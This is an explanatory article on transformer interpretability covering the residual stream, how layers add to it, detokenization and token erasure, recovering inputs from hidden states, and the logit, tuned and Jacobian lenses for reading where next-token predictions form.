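# Where a transformer's next-token prediction forms in the residual stream, and why each dimension carries several features

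## What is the residual stream?

The residual stream is a list of numbers that a transformer language model keeps for each position in its input text. Each layer updates the list by adding a number to every entry. At the start, the list identifies the piece of text at that position, and by the end it encodes the model's prediction of the next piece. Researchers often study what a model is computing internally by reading the list between layers.

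A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a part of a word or a single character. For example, in *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), "Data visualization empowers" splits into "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Most models that only generate text are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. To produce a longer text, the software chooses a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

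The residual-stream view of transformers comes from Anthropic's paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Engineers had already used additive "residual" connections for years, largely because they make deep networks easier to train. Elhage and colleagues described the running sum as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and all the layers exchange information through it.

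### From a token to a vector

*Week 1* of Northeastern University's interpretability course uses the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", with the answer "trumpet". If each word is one token, the model has four positions to work on, and it forms its prediction of the next token at the last one, "the".

The model stores a table, the embedding matrix, with one row for every token in its vocabulary. Each row holds d numbers, where d is the width of the model. At the fourth position, the model looks up the row for "the", and those d numbers become h_0, the first state of the residual stream there. The row is the same wherever "the" appears, so it contains nothing about jazz. Some models, such as GPT-2, also add a second vector that encodes the position in the text. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in its formal definition. Many newer models use position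 in the attention calculation instead of adding it to the stream.

Residual streams vary a good deal in size. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is still a standard subject for interpretability research. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) retrains it from scratch and gives its dimensions. Domyn Edge, a small open model from October 2026, appears in the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of model designs.

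| | GPT-2 small | Domyn Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the stream (d) | 768 | 2,560 |
| Layers | 12 | 36 |
| Vocabulary (tokens) | 50,257 | 115,272 |
| MLP neurons per layer | 3,072 | 9,728 |
| Parameters | 124 million | 3.93 billion |

In GPT-2 small the embedding matrix alone holds 50,257 × 768, or about 38.6 million, numbers. That is nearly a third of the model.

### What each layer adds

A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward network). Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP works on one position at a time.

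Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. At "the", a head computes a short vector called a query from the stream at that position. It also computes a vector called a key from the stream at every position up to and including "the". The head scores each position by taking the dot product of the query and that position's key (the sum of the products of their matching entries). It scales these scores and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. It also computes a third vector, the value, at each position and uses the weights to average the values. It multiplies this average by an output matrix to get a vector of length d, which the model adds to the stream at "the".

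If a head puts most of its weight on "Davis", the stream at "the" receives a transformed copy of part of what the stream at "Davis" held at that point. The copy is partial because each head's value vectors have only 64 numbers in GPT-2 small, while the stream has 768. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate computations, with separate weights, determine which position a head copies from and what it copies.

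The MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a list of d input weights, k, and a list of d output weights, v. The neuron takes the dot product of k with the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function g, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the neuron contributes its activation times v:

contribution of one neuron = g(k · h) × v

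The MLP's output is the sum of these contributions (newer designs such as Domyn Edge's add a gating step). Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called the input weights keys and the output weights values, and examined individual neurons in a 16-layer model with d = 1,024. The output weights of one neuron in layer 15 favoured the token "part" above all others. Of the 50 training passages that activated this neuron most strongly, 92% continued with "part", as in "owing in large part". Few neurons are this tidy, but the example shows how a neuron can detect a pattern in the stream and add a vector that favours certain tokens.

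Writing h_l for the stream at one position after layer l, the whole update is

h_l = h_(l-1) + attention_l + MLP_l

In the standard design, the MLP's input is h_(l-1) + attention_l, which includes the output of that layer's attention. Northeastern's course notes describe a variant in which attention and the MLP both take h_(l-1) as input, and the sum has the same form.

Substituting the formula into itself, layer after layer, gives the final vector of a model with L layers:

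h_L = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + (attention_2 + MLP_2) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

For GPT-2 small, this is a sum of 25 vectors, the embedding and 24 layer outputs. If you count each attention head separately, it is a sum of 157. What an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this.

Each term in the sum depends on the terms before it, because each layer computes its output from the stream as it stands at that point. Deleting attention_3 from the computation therefore also changes the terms after it.

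Before each part of a layer uses the stream, the model makes a normalised copy of it. The usual method, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each. Many current models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that modern models consistently normalise the input to each part, which leaves the stream itself a plain sum. Domyn Edge also normalises each part's output before adding it, which changes the size of the terms, but the stream is still a sum.

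Some of the largest recent models depart from the standard residual stream. In *mHC*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) developed a version with several parallel streams and learned mixing between them, and the *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* lists DeepSeek V4 among the models that use it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses a form of "attention residuals". In the full version of that method, described in *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer receives a mixture of the earlier layers' outputs with weights that depend on the input, whereas a standard model weights them all equally. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and don't carry over directly to models with several streams. Most of what researchers know about the residual stream therefore concerns the standard version.

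### From the last vector to a prediction

After the last layer, the model normalises h_L and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's column with the normalised vector is that token's logit, or raw score. GPT-2 small and Domyn Edge use the same weights for embedding and unembedding, while other models learn separate matrices.

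The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The model's next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "trumpet" is 2 higher than that of "piano", the model gives "trumpet" about 7.4 times the probability of "piano", since exp(2) ≈ 7.4.

Because a dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, each term in h_L contributes separately to each logit. Ferrando and colleagues write the output as a sum of contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each MLP. This split is exact if the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed. For the same reason, researchers can apply the unembedding to an intermediate state such as h_6, a technique known as the logit lens.

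Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, which would look up the current token's embedding and unembed it straight away. At best, it could reproduce how often each token follows each other token in the training text, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". It would predict the same common nouns for every prompt ending in "the". This direct path from embedding to unembedding exists in every transformer, because h_0 is always one of the terms in the sum. The layers must supply whatever makes "trumpet" more likely here than after some other "the".

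### Coordinates, directions and neurons

Researchers say a component "reads from" the stream when it takes dot products with it, and "writes to" the stream when it adds a vector to it. Reading doesn't remove anything from the stream, so any number of later components can read the same information.

Both operations involve directions, which are vectors of length one in the same d-dimensional space as the stream vector. A direction usually has nonzero components along many coordinates, where a coordinate is one of the d numbers in the stream vector. Reading along a direction means taking the dot product of the stream vector with it.

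Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, h = (3, 1), and a neuron has input weights k = (0.6, 0.8) and output weights v = (−0.8, 0.6). The dot product of k and h is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. If the neuron only zeroes out negative inputs, its activation is also 2.6, because the dot product is positive. The neuron then adds 2.6 × v = (−2.08, 1.56) to the stream, which becomes (0.92, 2.56).

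Both coordinates have changed a lot, but a later component that reads along k still gets 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 2.56 = 2.6, as before, because v is perpendicular to k. A component that reads along v now gets 0.8 instead of −1.8. The neuron has changed only what lies along v and left the information along k intact, even though the first coordinate fell from 3 to 0.92.

The example also shows how two distant components can connect. If a neuron in layer 2 writes along v and a neuron in layer 9 reads along a direction k', the first neuron directly adds its activation times v · k' to the second neuron's input, apart from the rescaling by normalisation. Elhage and colleagues call products like v · k' virtual weights. They link every layer directly to every later one.

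An MLP neuron is a third kind of object, though people often use "neuron" loosely for any number inside a network. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word for a value that has passed through its own nonlinear function, and call other individual values units or dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 coordinates at each position, shared by all 12 layers, while the model has 36,864 MLP neurons, 3,072 in each layer. Each neuron has two directions in the stream, one it reads along and one it writes along. Because a stream coordinate has no nonlinear function of its own, a finding about individual neurons does not automatically apply to individual coordinates.

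Directions matter because most researchers look there for features, meaning properties of the text or of the coming output that the model represents. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the view that features are best thought of as directions in the model's internal space. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but for far more that are nearly perpendicular, which is the basis of what researchers call superposition.

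### One vector with several jobs

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes how the residual stream vector at a single position changes across layers. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, the unembedding matrix can decode the next-token prediction directly from it. At the token "the", for example, the same d numbers that first encode "the" have to end up encoding "trumpet".

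The stream at a position must predict the next token and also carry information that later positions can use. For example, the model is trained to predict the next token at every position, so the stream at "Davis", the second token, must end as a prediction of whatever follows the name. But when an attention head at "the" looks back at "Davis" in layer l, it can read only the stream there after layer l−1. If the model has by then combined "Miles" with "Davis" and retrieved something about a jazz musician, that information must be in the stream at "Davis" for the head to use it. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Only h_L, the state after the last layer, doesn't have to carry information for later positions, because no attention follows it.

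Elhage and colleagues preferred the term "residual stream" to the older "embedding" partly because they believed that some of the stream's directions often carry information about tokens other than the one at its own position. In a middle layer, the numbers at "Davis" may have to represent the surname, a guess at the next word, and some facts about a trumpeter that will only be useful two positions later. The architecture doesn't reserve coordinates for any of these.

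## What happens to the current token as the layers go by?

The embedding of the current token is already a rough prediction of the next one, since even a transformer with no layers can learn which tokens tend to follow which. A model that predicts from the current token alone is called a bigram model. Its scores form a table with one row per current token and one column per possible next token. Ideally, each row matches the log frequencies of the tokens that follow the current one in the training text, up to a constant.

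For GPT-2's vocabulary, the table has about 2.5 billion entries. Separate embedding and unembedding matrices of width 768 contain about 77 million numbers, so they can only approximate the table.

### The "Barack" example

Suppose the stream has three coordinates and starts as (2, 1, 0) at the token "Barack". A layer then adds (−1, 2, 0), which makes it (1, 3, 0). Ignoring normalisation, the readings along three directions are:

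| What the reading measures | Direction | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token is "Barack" | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Logit of "Obama" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Logit of "the" | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −1.8 |

If "Obama" and "the" were the only possible next tokens, "Obama" would start with 94% of the probability, since 1 / (1 + exp(−2.8)) ≈ 0.94. After the layer, it would have 99%. Most of the gain comes from the logit of "the" falling by 1.2, while the logit of "Obama" rises by 0.4.

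The first coordinate supplies all of the current-token reading and 1.6 of the 2.2 for "Obama". When the layer lowers this coordinate by 1, the current-token reading halves and "Obama" loses 0.8, which the second coordinate more than makes up for. The prediction improves, but a later layer that uses the current token gets a weaker signal.

A layer can raise the next-token prediction without lowering the current-token reading. If the layer had added (0, 2, 0), "Obama" would have risen to 3.4 and the current-token reading would have stayed at 2. We therefore need experiments to find out whether trained models keep the current token readable.

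### Tied embeddings and the first MLP

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying. A tied model with no layers is a poor bigram model because the score for one token following another is the dot product of their embeddings, which is the same in either order. "Barack" after "Obama" scores as high as "Obama" after "Barack". In a long text sampled from such a model, the two orders would be equally common.

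Repeated tokens are a further problem. In a tied model, a token's score after itself is the squared length of its embedding. If the embedding of "Barack" is (2, 1, 0), "Barack" gets a logit of 2² + 1² = 5 as its own successor, against 2.2 for "Obama", so "Barack Barack" is about 16 times as likely as "Barack Obama". Longer vectors for other tokens don't solve this in general, because the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the average of their squared lengths. In any pair of tokens, at least one gets a score after itself at least as high as the other token gets after it. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blog post that introduced the logit lens, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted that unembedding GPT-2's embeddings directly gives nearly all the probability to the input token.

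The first MLP can break the symmetry because it can add a different vector for each token, which need not resemble the token's embedding. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of an attention head in GPT-2 small, treats the first MLP's output as the model's "effective embedding". With attention switched off, this output depends only on the current token, like the embedding. The researchers ran the model on 3,000 documents and subtracted the original embedding from the stream just after the first MLP. The average loss, which measures prediction error, fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. GPT-2 small therefore hardly needs the original embedding after its first layer, presumably because the MLP has written the useful information about the token along other directions.

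Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the weights that make bigram predictions in trained GPT-2 and Pythia models. They kept the embeddings and trained a mask that sets most of the other weights to zero, so that the remaining ones reproduce bigram probabilities. About 10 million weights were enough in models of every size they tried. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings gave predictions whose token-by-token errors had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a real bigram model. The first MLP held more of these weights than any other part of the network. Deleting these weights from the full model made it repeat a single frequent token, whereas deleting a random set of the same size and layout had almost no effect.

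Pythia models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so tying them can't be the only reason the first MLP has this role. The same concentration appeared in masks for randomly initialised models, although those reproduced bigrams less well. Some of the pattern may therefore come from the architecture and the training objective.

Tying also makes the embedding resemble an output matrix more than an input matrix. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of the open model OLMo-1B. They fitted the best linear map between each pair of matrices and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The tied matrix had an average similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output matrix, but only 0.53 with its input matrix. Early in training,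 the shared matrix receives much larger updates from the output side than from the input side. When the researchers scaled up the input-side updates, the bias toward the output matrix shrank.

A tied embedding therefore mostly encodes the token as an output, but it is a worse starting point for the prediction. Even with a trained linear correction, predictions from the tied model's embeddings were 9.2 bits away from the final output, compared with 7.0 bits for the untied model. The two OLMo-1B models were trained on different versions of the data, which may explain part of the gap.

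Many small models still tie their embedding and unembedding matrices, because these hold a large share of the parameters. In Pythia 70M, which doesn't tie them, they account for 73% of all parameters. Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 as untied. Tying may even help small models slightly. In *onóna* (2026), an untied model with 142 million parameters ended with a loss 0.009 higher than its tied counterpart.

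### Joining word pieces

When a word is split into several tokens, the last piece can be misleading on its own. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, gave Llama 2 7B the word "advanced" split into "advance" and "d". The model's next-token predictions included "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". When they split the word into "ad" and "vanced" instead, the predictions nearly matched those for the intact word.

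Early layers usually combine the pieces of a split word, a process researchers call detokenization. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that are normally one token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". They compared the residual stream at the last piece with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. At layer 15 of Llama 2 7B, the closest match was the whole word in more than 80% of cases. The share fell in later layers, possibly because the stream was turning into a prediction of the next token.

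Words that always take several tokens have no single embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the residual stream vector at the word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the correct word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer.

Busigin and Pinter traced the mechanism with activation patching, which replaces part of an internal vector with its value from another run. They used pairs such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", which share their last piece. Llama 2 7B joins the first pair well and the second badly. They measured success by comparing the residual stream at the last piece, late in the model, with the stream for the intact word.

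They then copied the attention output of the second layer (layer 1 in the paper, which counts from zero) from the successful run into the failed one. Across 6,409 pairs, this moved the stream 53% of the way towards the word from the successful run, here "poor". For pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output moved the stream only 1% of the way, while copying the second layer's MLP output moved it 53%. Attention thus carries a signal about the earlier piece to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there.

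The same division of labour appeared in twelve models from eight families. The process took one to five layers in models that use position inside the attention calculation, and five to ten in models that add a learned position vector to the stream. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) had already found parts of this process from a model's weights, without running the model on any text.

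Researchers disagree about what the MLP does here. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving words from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter argue against a discrete lookup, because similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as they scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal size. This is fairly weak evidence, since scaling the output reveals little about how the MLP produced it.

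### Does the stream lose the token?

In 2020, nostalgebraist found that the input token almost disappeared from GPT-2's logit lens readout after the first layer. The readout there already looked more like the final prediction than like the input. Nostalgebraist had expected the readout to change gradually across the middle layers, from something like the input to something like the output.

An addendum to *interpreting GPT* qualified this. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000 tokens, well above chance. In a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the rare word "plasma" stayed unusually visible after its first appearance. The model later copied the word correctly, so some information about it must have survived.

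Chang and Bergen tested the observation on many more tokens. For each layer, they fitted one linear map from the stream back to the input embeddings and another to the final stream vectors, then measured how much each map rotates the space. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the median rotation to the input from 0 to 56.2 degrees and reduced the rotation to the output from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. This supports the sudden change nostalgebraist saw. But a rotation moves information to other directions without destroying it, so the lens can miss information that is still in the stream, because it reads only along the directions in the unembedding matrix.

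A probe can detect the token along any direction. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. Each probe used the stream vector from one position at one layer to predict one of the three previous tokens, the current token or the next token. They trained a separate probe for every layer and token offset on 428,000 tokens of varied text.

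On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the next token rose. At the last token of a multi-token name or word, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the decline was much sharper. Feucht and colleagues place this sharper decline around layer 10 in Llama 2 7B. They call it token erasure and suggest the model overwrites the separate tokens as it forms a representation of the whole name or word.

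Several checks suggest the effect is real. It also appeared in Wikipedia articles. It was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names, so the probes weren't simply bad at recognising tokens that occur in names. When a name was a single token, probes could still identify the token before it almost every time.

The link to word formation is less certain. Feucht and colleagues built a score to detect erasure and used it to extract the model's "implicit vocabulary" from 500 Wikipedia articles. For Llama 2 7B, 44.9% of the extracted sequences were multi-token words or names, but the method missed the great majority of such words and names in the text. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the extracted sequences were multi-token words or names.

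Kaplan and colleagues' results fit the idea that the stream replaces a word's last piece with the whole word. In the same model, Llama 2 7B, the last piece becomes hard to read from the stream around layer 10, and the whole word is easiest to read around layer 15. For example, the stream at "ts", the last piece of "cats", may lose "ts" because it now represents "cats".

### Recovering a token that a probe can't read

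The "erased" information can, in principle, almost always be recovered. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only transformers almost never map two different prompts to the same final vector. A map that always gives different inputs different outputs is called injective, and each of its outputs identifies a single input.

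The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' final vectors as a function of the model's weights. With smooth activation functions, this function is analytic, meaning a power series describes it near any point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of being in it. For any two different prompts, some choice of weights gives different vectors, so the distance can't be zero everywhere. The paper also shows that a finite number of ordinary training steps almost surely doesn't move the weights into that set. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

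Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the vectors for 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) in six models and found no two that were identical. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model's weights and one layer's stream vectors at every position. Starting at the first position, it runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one that reproduces the observed vector. It then repeats this for each later position, given the tokens already recovered. On GPT-2 small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Recovering the whole prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but the paper leaves an efficient method to future work.

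In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search on GPT-2 small's last layer. They adjusted a continuous vector until the model reproduced the target, then picked a nearby token. This method recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more steps and more candidates. Most errors involved common grammatical words, whose embeddings lie close together.

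These methods succeed where a linear probe fails because they use much more than a probe does. A linear probe has one fixed set of weights for each token and has to work in every context. Suppose the current token is A or B, the word before it is X or Y, and the stream has two coordinates:

| | After X | After Y |
|---|---|---|
| Current token A | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Current token B | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

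All four vectors are different, so each one identifies its token. But no linear probe can separate A from B. For any choice of weights, the probe's outputs average zero over the two A vectors and also over the two B vectors, so no threshold can put both A's on one side and both B's on the other. If you already know that the previous word is X, the second coordinate distinguishes A from B. SIPIT can use this kind of information at every position because it has already recovered the earlier tokens.

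A token's effect on the residual stream can also be too small for a probe to detect. If swapping one token for another shifts the stream by 0.001, while changes of context shift it by 1 in the same direction, a probe will usually fail to tell the two tokens apart. An exact comparison with the model's own output can still detect the difference.

The theorem and the erasure results are therefore compatible. The theorem also holds for an untrained model with random weights, so it doesn't show that the model can use the information. Attention heads compute their values by multiplying the normalised stream by a matrix, so they too can pick up only linearly readable information. An MLP can do more because its neurons can combine coordinates nonlinearly. In the example above, a few neurons could separate A from B by computing whether the two coordinates have the same sign.

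### Giving deep layers the original token

If each position's token becomes harder to read with depth, attention in the deep layers may have trouble copying tokens from earlier positions. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether supplying the token directly helps. They trained small models from scratch in which some layers computed their value vectors from the original token embedding instead of the current residual stream. Queries and keys still came from the stream, so context determined which positions each head attended to.

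A 12-layer model with 135 million parameters gave these results (lower loss is better, and every version had the same computing budget):

| Source of the value vectors | Layers changed | Loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Stream (standard) | None | 0.854 |
| Stream, with a learned scale | Last 4 | 0.858 |
| Token embedding, with a learned scale | Last 4 | 0.845 |
| Both, with learned scales | Last 4 | 0.845 |
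| First layer's values, reused | All 12 | 0.872 |

In the last third of the layers, values that contained no context worked better than standard ones, and adding the standard values back brought no gain. The learned scale doesn't explain the improvement, since it didn't help the standard values. In the bottom row, every layer reuses the first layer's values, which also depend only on the token, and the model gets worse, so the earlier layers seem to need context in the values they copy.

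He and colleagues then replaced the calculation with a learned table that stores a value vector for every token in each of these deep layers. In a model with 780 million parameters, the table lowered the loss from 0.722 to 0.714 and raised the average score on 21 benchmarks from 0.260 to 0.272. Computing the values from the embedding, without a table, lowered the loss to 0.719 but left the benchmark score almost unchanged at 0.259. Some of the table's advantage may come from the many parameters it adds.

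One explanation for these results is that by the last third of the layers, the stream at an earlier position consists largely of a prediction of the next token, so a head that needs the original token does better with a clean copy of it. He and colleagues didn't establish the cause, and they tested only models trained with the new design. Existing models learned to work without the extra copy, so their deep layers may rely more on context in their attention values than the tested models do.

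## At which layers does the next-token prediction appear?

A transformer outputs a prediction only after its last layer, but the prediction forms in the residual stream before that. To see where, researchers use methods called lenses, which convert the stream vector at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities. The three main lenses often give different results for how early the prediction appears, and the answer also depends on what you count as a prediction.

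### When has a prediction formed?

Suppose a model with 32 layers ends up giving "trumpet" 80% of the probability after "Miles Davis plays the". These invented numbers show what a lens might read at earlier layers:

| Layer | "trumpet" | "piano" | All other tokens | Rank of "trumpet" | Distance from final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 6% | 89% | 3 | 2.9 bits |
| 16 | 30% | 35% | 35% | 2 | 0.8 bits |
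| 24 | 45% | 25% | 30% | 1 | 0.4 bits |
| 32 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 1 | 0 bits |

The layer at which the prediction forms depends on what you count as formed. "Trumpet" is in the top three by layer 8 and in first place at layer 24, but the probabilities keep changing until layer 32.

The distance in the last column is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

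KL = sum over tokens of p × log2(p / q)

Here p is a token's final probability and q is its probability according to the lens. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. (For simplicity, the table treats all other tokens as one.)

### The logit lens

The logit lens treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. It normalises h_l, the stream after layer l, and applies the unembedding, written U here:

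logit lens = softmax(U(norm(h_l)))

The final vector is h_l plus everything that the later layers add, so the lens simply leaves out those additions. It needs no training.

The lens assumes that every layer represents the next token in the same coordinates as the last layer, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and the unembedding reads "trumpet" along (1, 0) and "piano" along (0, 1). At layer 6, the model might represent evidence for "trumpet" in the second coordinate, and a later layer might swap the two coordinates. If h_6 = (0, 2), the lens gives "piano" a logit of 2 and "trumpet" a logit of 0 (ignoring normalisation), although the model eventually predicts "trumpet".

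In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gave two reasons why real models might mostly keep the same coordinates. Layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, so information stays where it is unless a layer moves it. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. In the largest, 48-layer GPT-2, the intermediate readings often made sense. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", and in later layers the correct "oregressive".

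The logit lens works much less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

They also tested whether the lens systematically favours certain tokens. They averaged its probabilities over many texts and compared the result with the model's own average. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages were 4 to 5 bits apart. By comparison, the averages for Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, were only 0.0068 bits apart.

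### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in the same paper, corrects the vector before unembedding it:

tuned lens = softmax(U(norm(A_l h_l + b_l)))

Each layer l has its own d × d matrix A_l and vector b_l of d numbers. The matrix can move information into the final layer's coordinates. In the two-coordinate example, training would make A_6 swap the coordinates back. The vector b_l adds what the later layers would add on average. For GPT-2 small, the correction has 590,592 parameters per layer, far fewer than a new unembedding matrix would need.

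Training adjusts only A_l and b_l, to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final probabilities and those of the lens. The lens therefore learns to match the model's final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

The tuned lens had much lower prediction error than the logit lens in every model family Belrose and colleagues tested. They also identified the directions that most affect the lens and removed them from the model's residual stream. Removing them tended to change the model's output disproportionately, so the lens relies at least partly on directions the model also uses.

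However, the training objective tends to make the lens show the answer before the model has computed it. Suppose that at layer 10 the stream encodes that the next word is a colour, but not yet which one. The lens minimises the KL divergence by outputting the average of the model's final predictions over all contexts with this signal. If "red" is the most common colour in those contexts, the lens ranks "red" first, even when the answer is "purple". When the answer happens to be "red", the model therefore appears to have computed it by layer 10.

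Something like this seems to happen in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a prompt that the model can answer with "red" only by first identifying Mars. With layer numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. Anthropic's lens, which the next section explains, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

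### An English detour

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the older logit lens in *Do Llamas Work in English?* because of the same tendency. They were testing whether Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, passes through English when it works in other languages. A tuned lens learns to show the final, non-English token, so it could have hidden any English predictions in the earlier layers.

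In one task, the model had to translate French words into Chinese, for example "fleur" (flower) into "花". The researchers chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could read the probabilities of the Chinese and English words at every layer. They tested models with 32, 40 and 80 layers.

In the first half of the layers, neither "花" nor "flower" had any noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply around the middle and declined, while that of "花" grew slowly. "花" became more probable than "flower" late in the model, and its probability rose steeply in the last five layers. The results for German, French and Russian were similar.

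Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts mostly independently of language, but closer to English words than to words in other languages. If so, the model isn't necessarily translating into English and back. On this view, it has computed the next concept by the middle layers and selects the language near the end. Whether the prediction has formed halfway through then depends on whether you count "flower" as the right answer.

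### The Jacobian lens

The Claude study used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Like the tuned lens, it corrects for changes of coordinates between layers. It gets the correction by measuring how changes to the residual stream affect the model's later computation, whereas the tuned lens learns it by matching outputs.

If you change the stream slightly at layer l and position t, the final vector changes at that position and possibly at later ones. For small changes, the effect is approximately linear, and a d × d matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of a final vector per unit of change in one coordinate at layer l. The J-lens averages these matrices:

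J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens = softmax(U(norm(J_l h_l)))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the J-lens becomes the logit lens. In the example where a later layer swaps two coordinates, J_6 is the matrix that swaps them, so the J-lens correctly shows "trumpet".

A third coordinate shows how the J-lens differs from the tuned lens. Suppose it is high in texts about jazz, but neither the later layers nor the unembedding use it. Since "trumpet" is common in such texts, the tuned lens could learn to raise the score of "trumpet" whenever this coordinate is high. The J-lens gives the coordinate no weight, because changing it has no effect on the output.

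The researchers averaged over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, because a direction's effect depends on context. For example, strengthening a direction that represents Mars might make "red" more likely in a question about colour, "fourth" more likely in a question about the order of the planets, and "Mars" more likely in many other texts. Averaging keeps the effect these contexts share, which is presumably to make "Mars" more likely, and weakens the effects specific to one question.

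The lens includes later positions because the model may store information at one position and use it only at a later one. A lens limited to the current position would miss these effects. In practice, including later positions made little difference to the results.

The J-lens is bad at anticipating the next token, which it isn't designed to do. Through most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, its KL divergence from the final prediction was higher than that of the uncorrected logit lens. The tuned lens had the lowest divergence at every depth. The absence of the next token from the J-lens readout is therefore weak evidence that the residual stream contains no prediction, especially as the lens often shows other things the model is working on.

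### Early, middle and late layers in Claude

The researchers measured how often the J-lens's top tokens at each layer included the token that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finally ranked first. This accuracy was close to zero through most of the early layers. It rose slightly around layer 38 of 100, climbed slowly through the middle layers and increased steeply after about layer 92.

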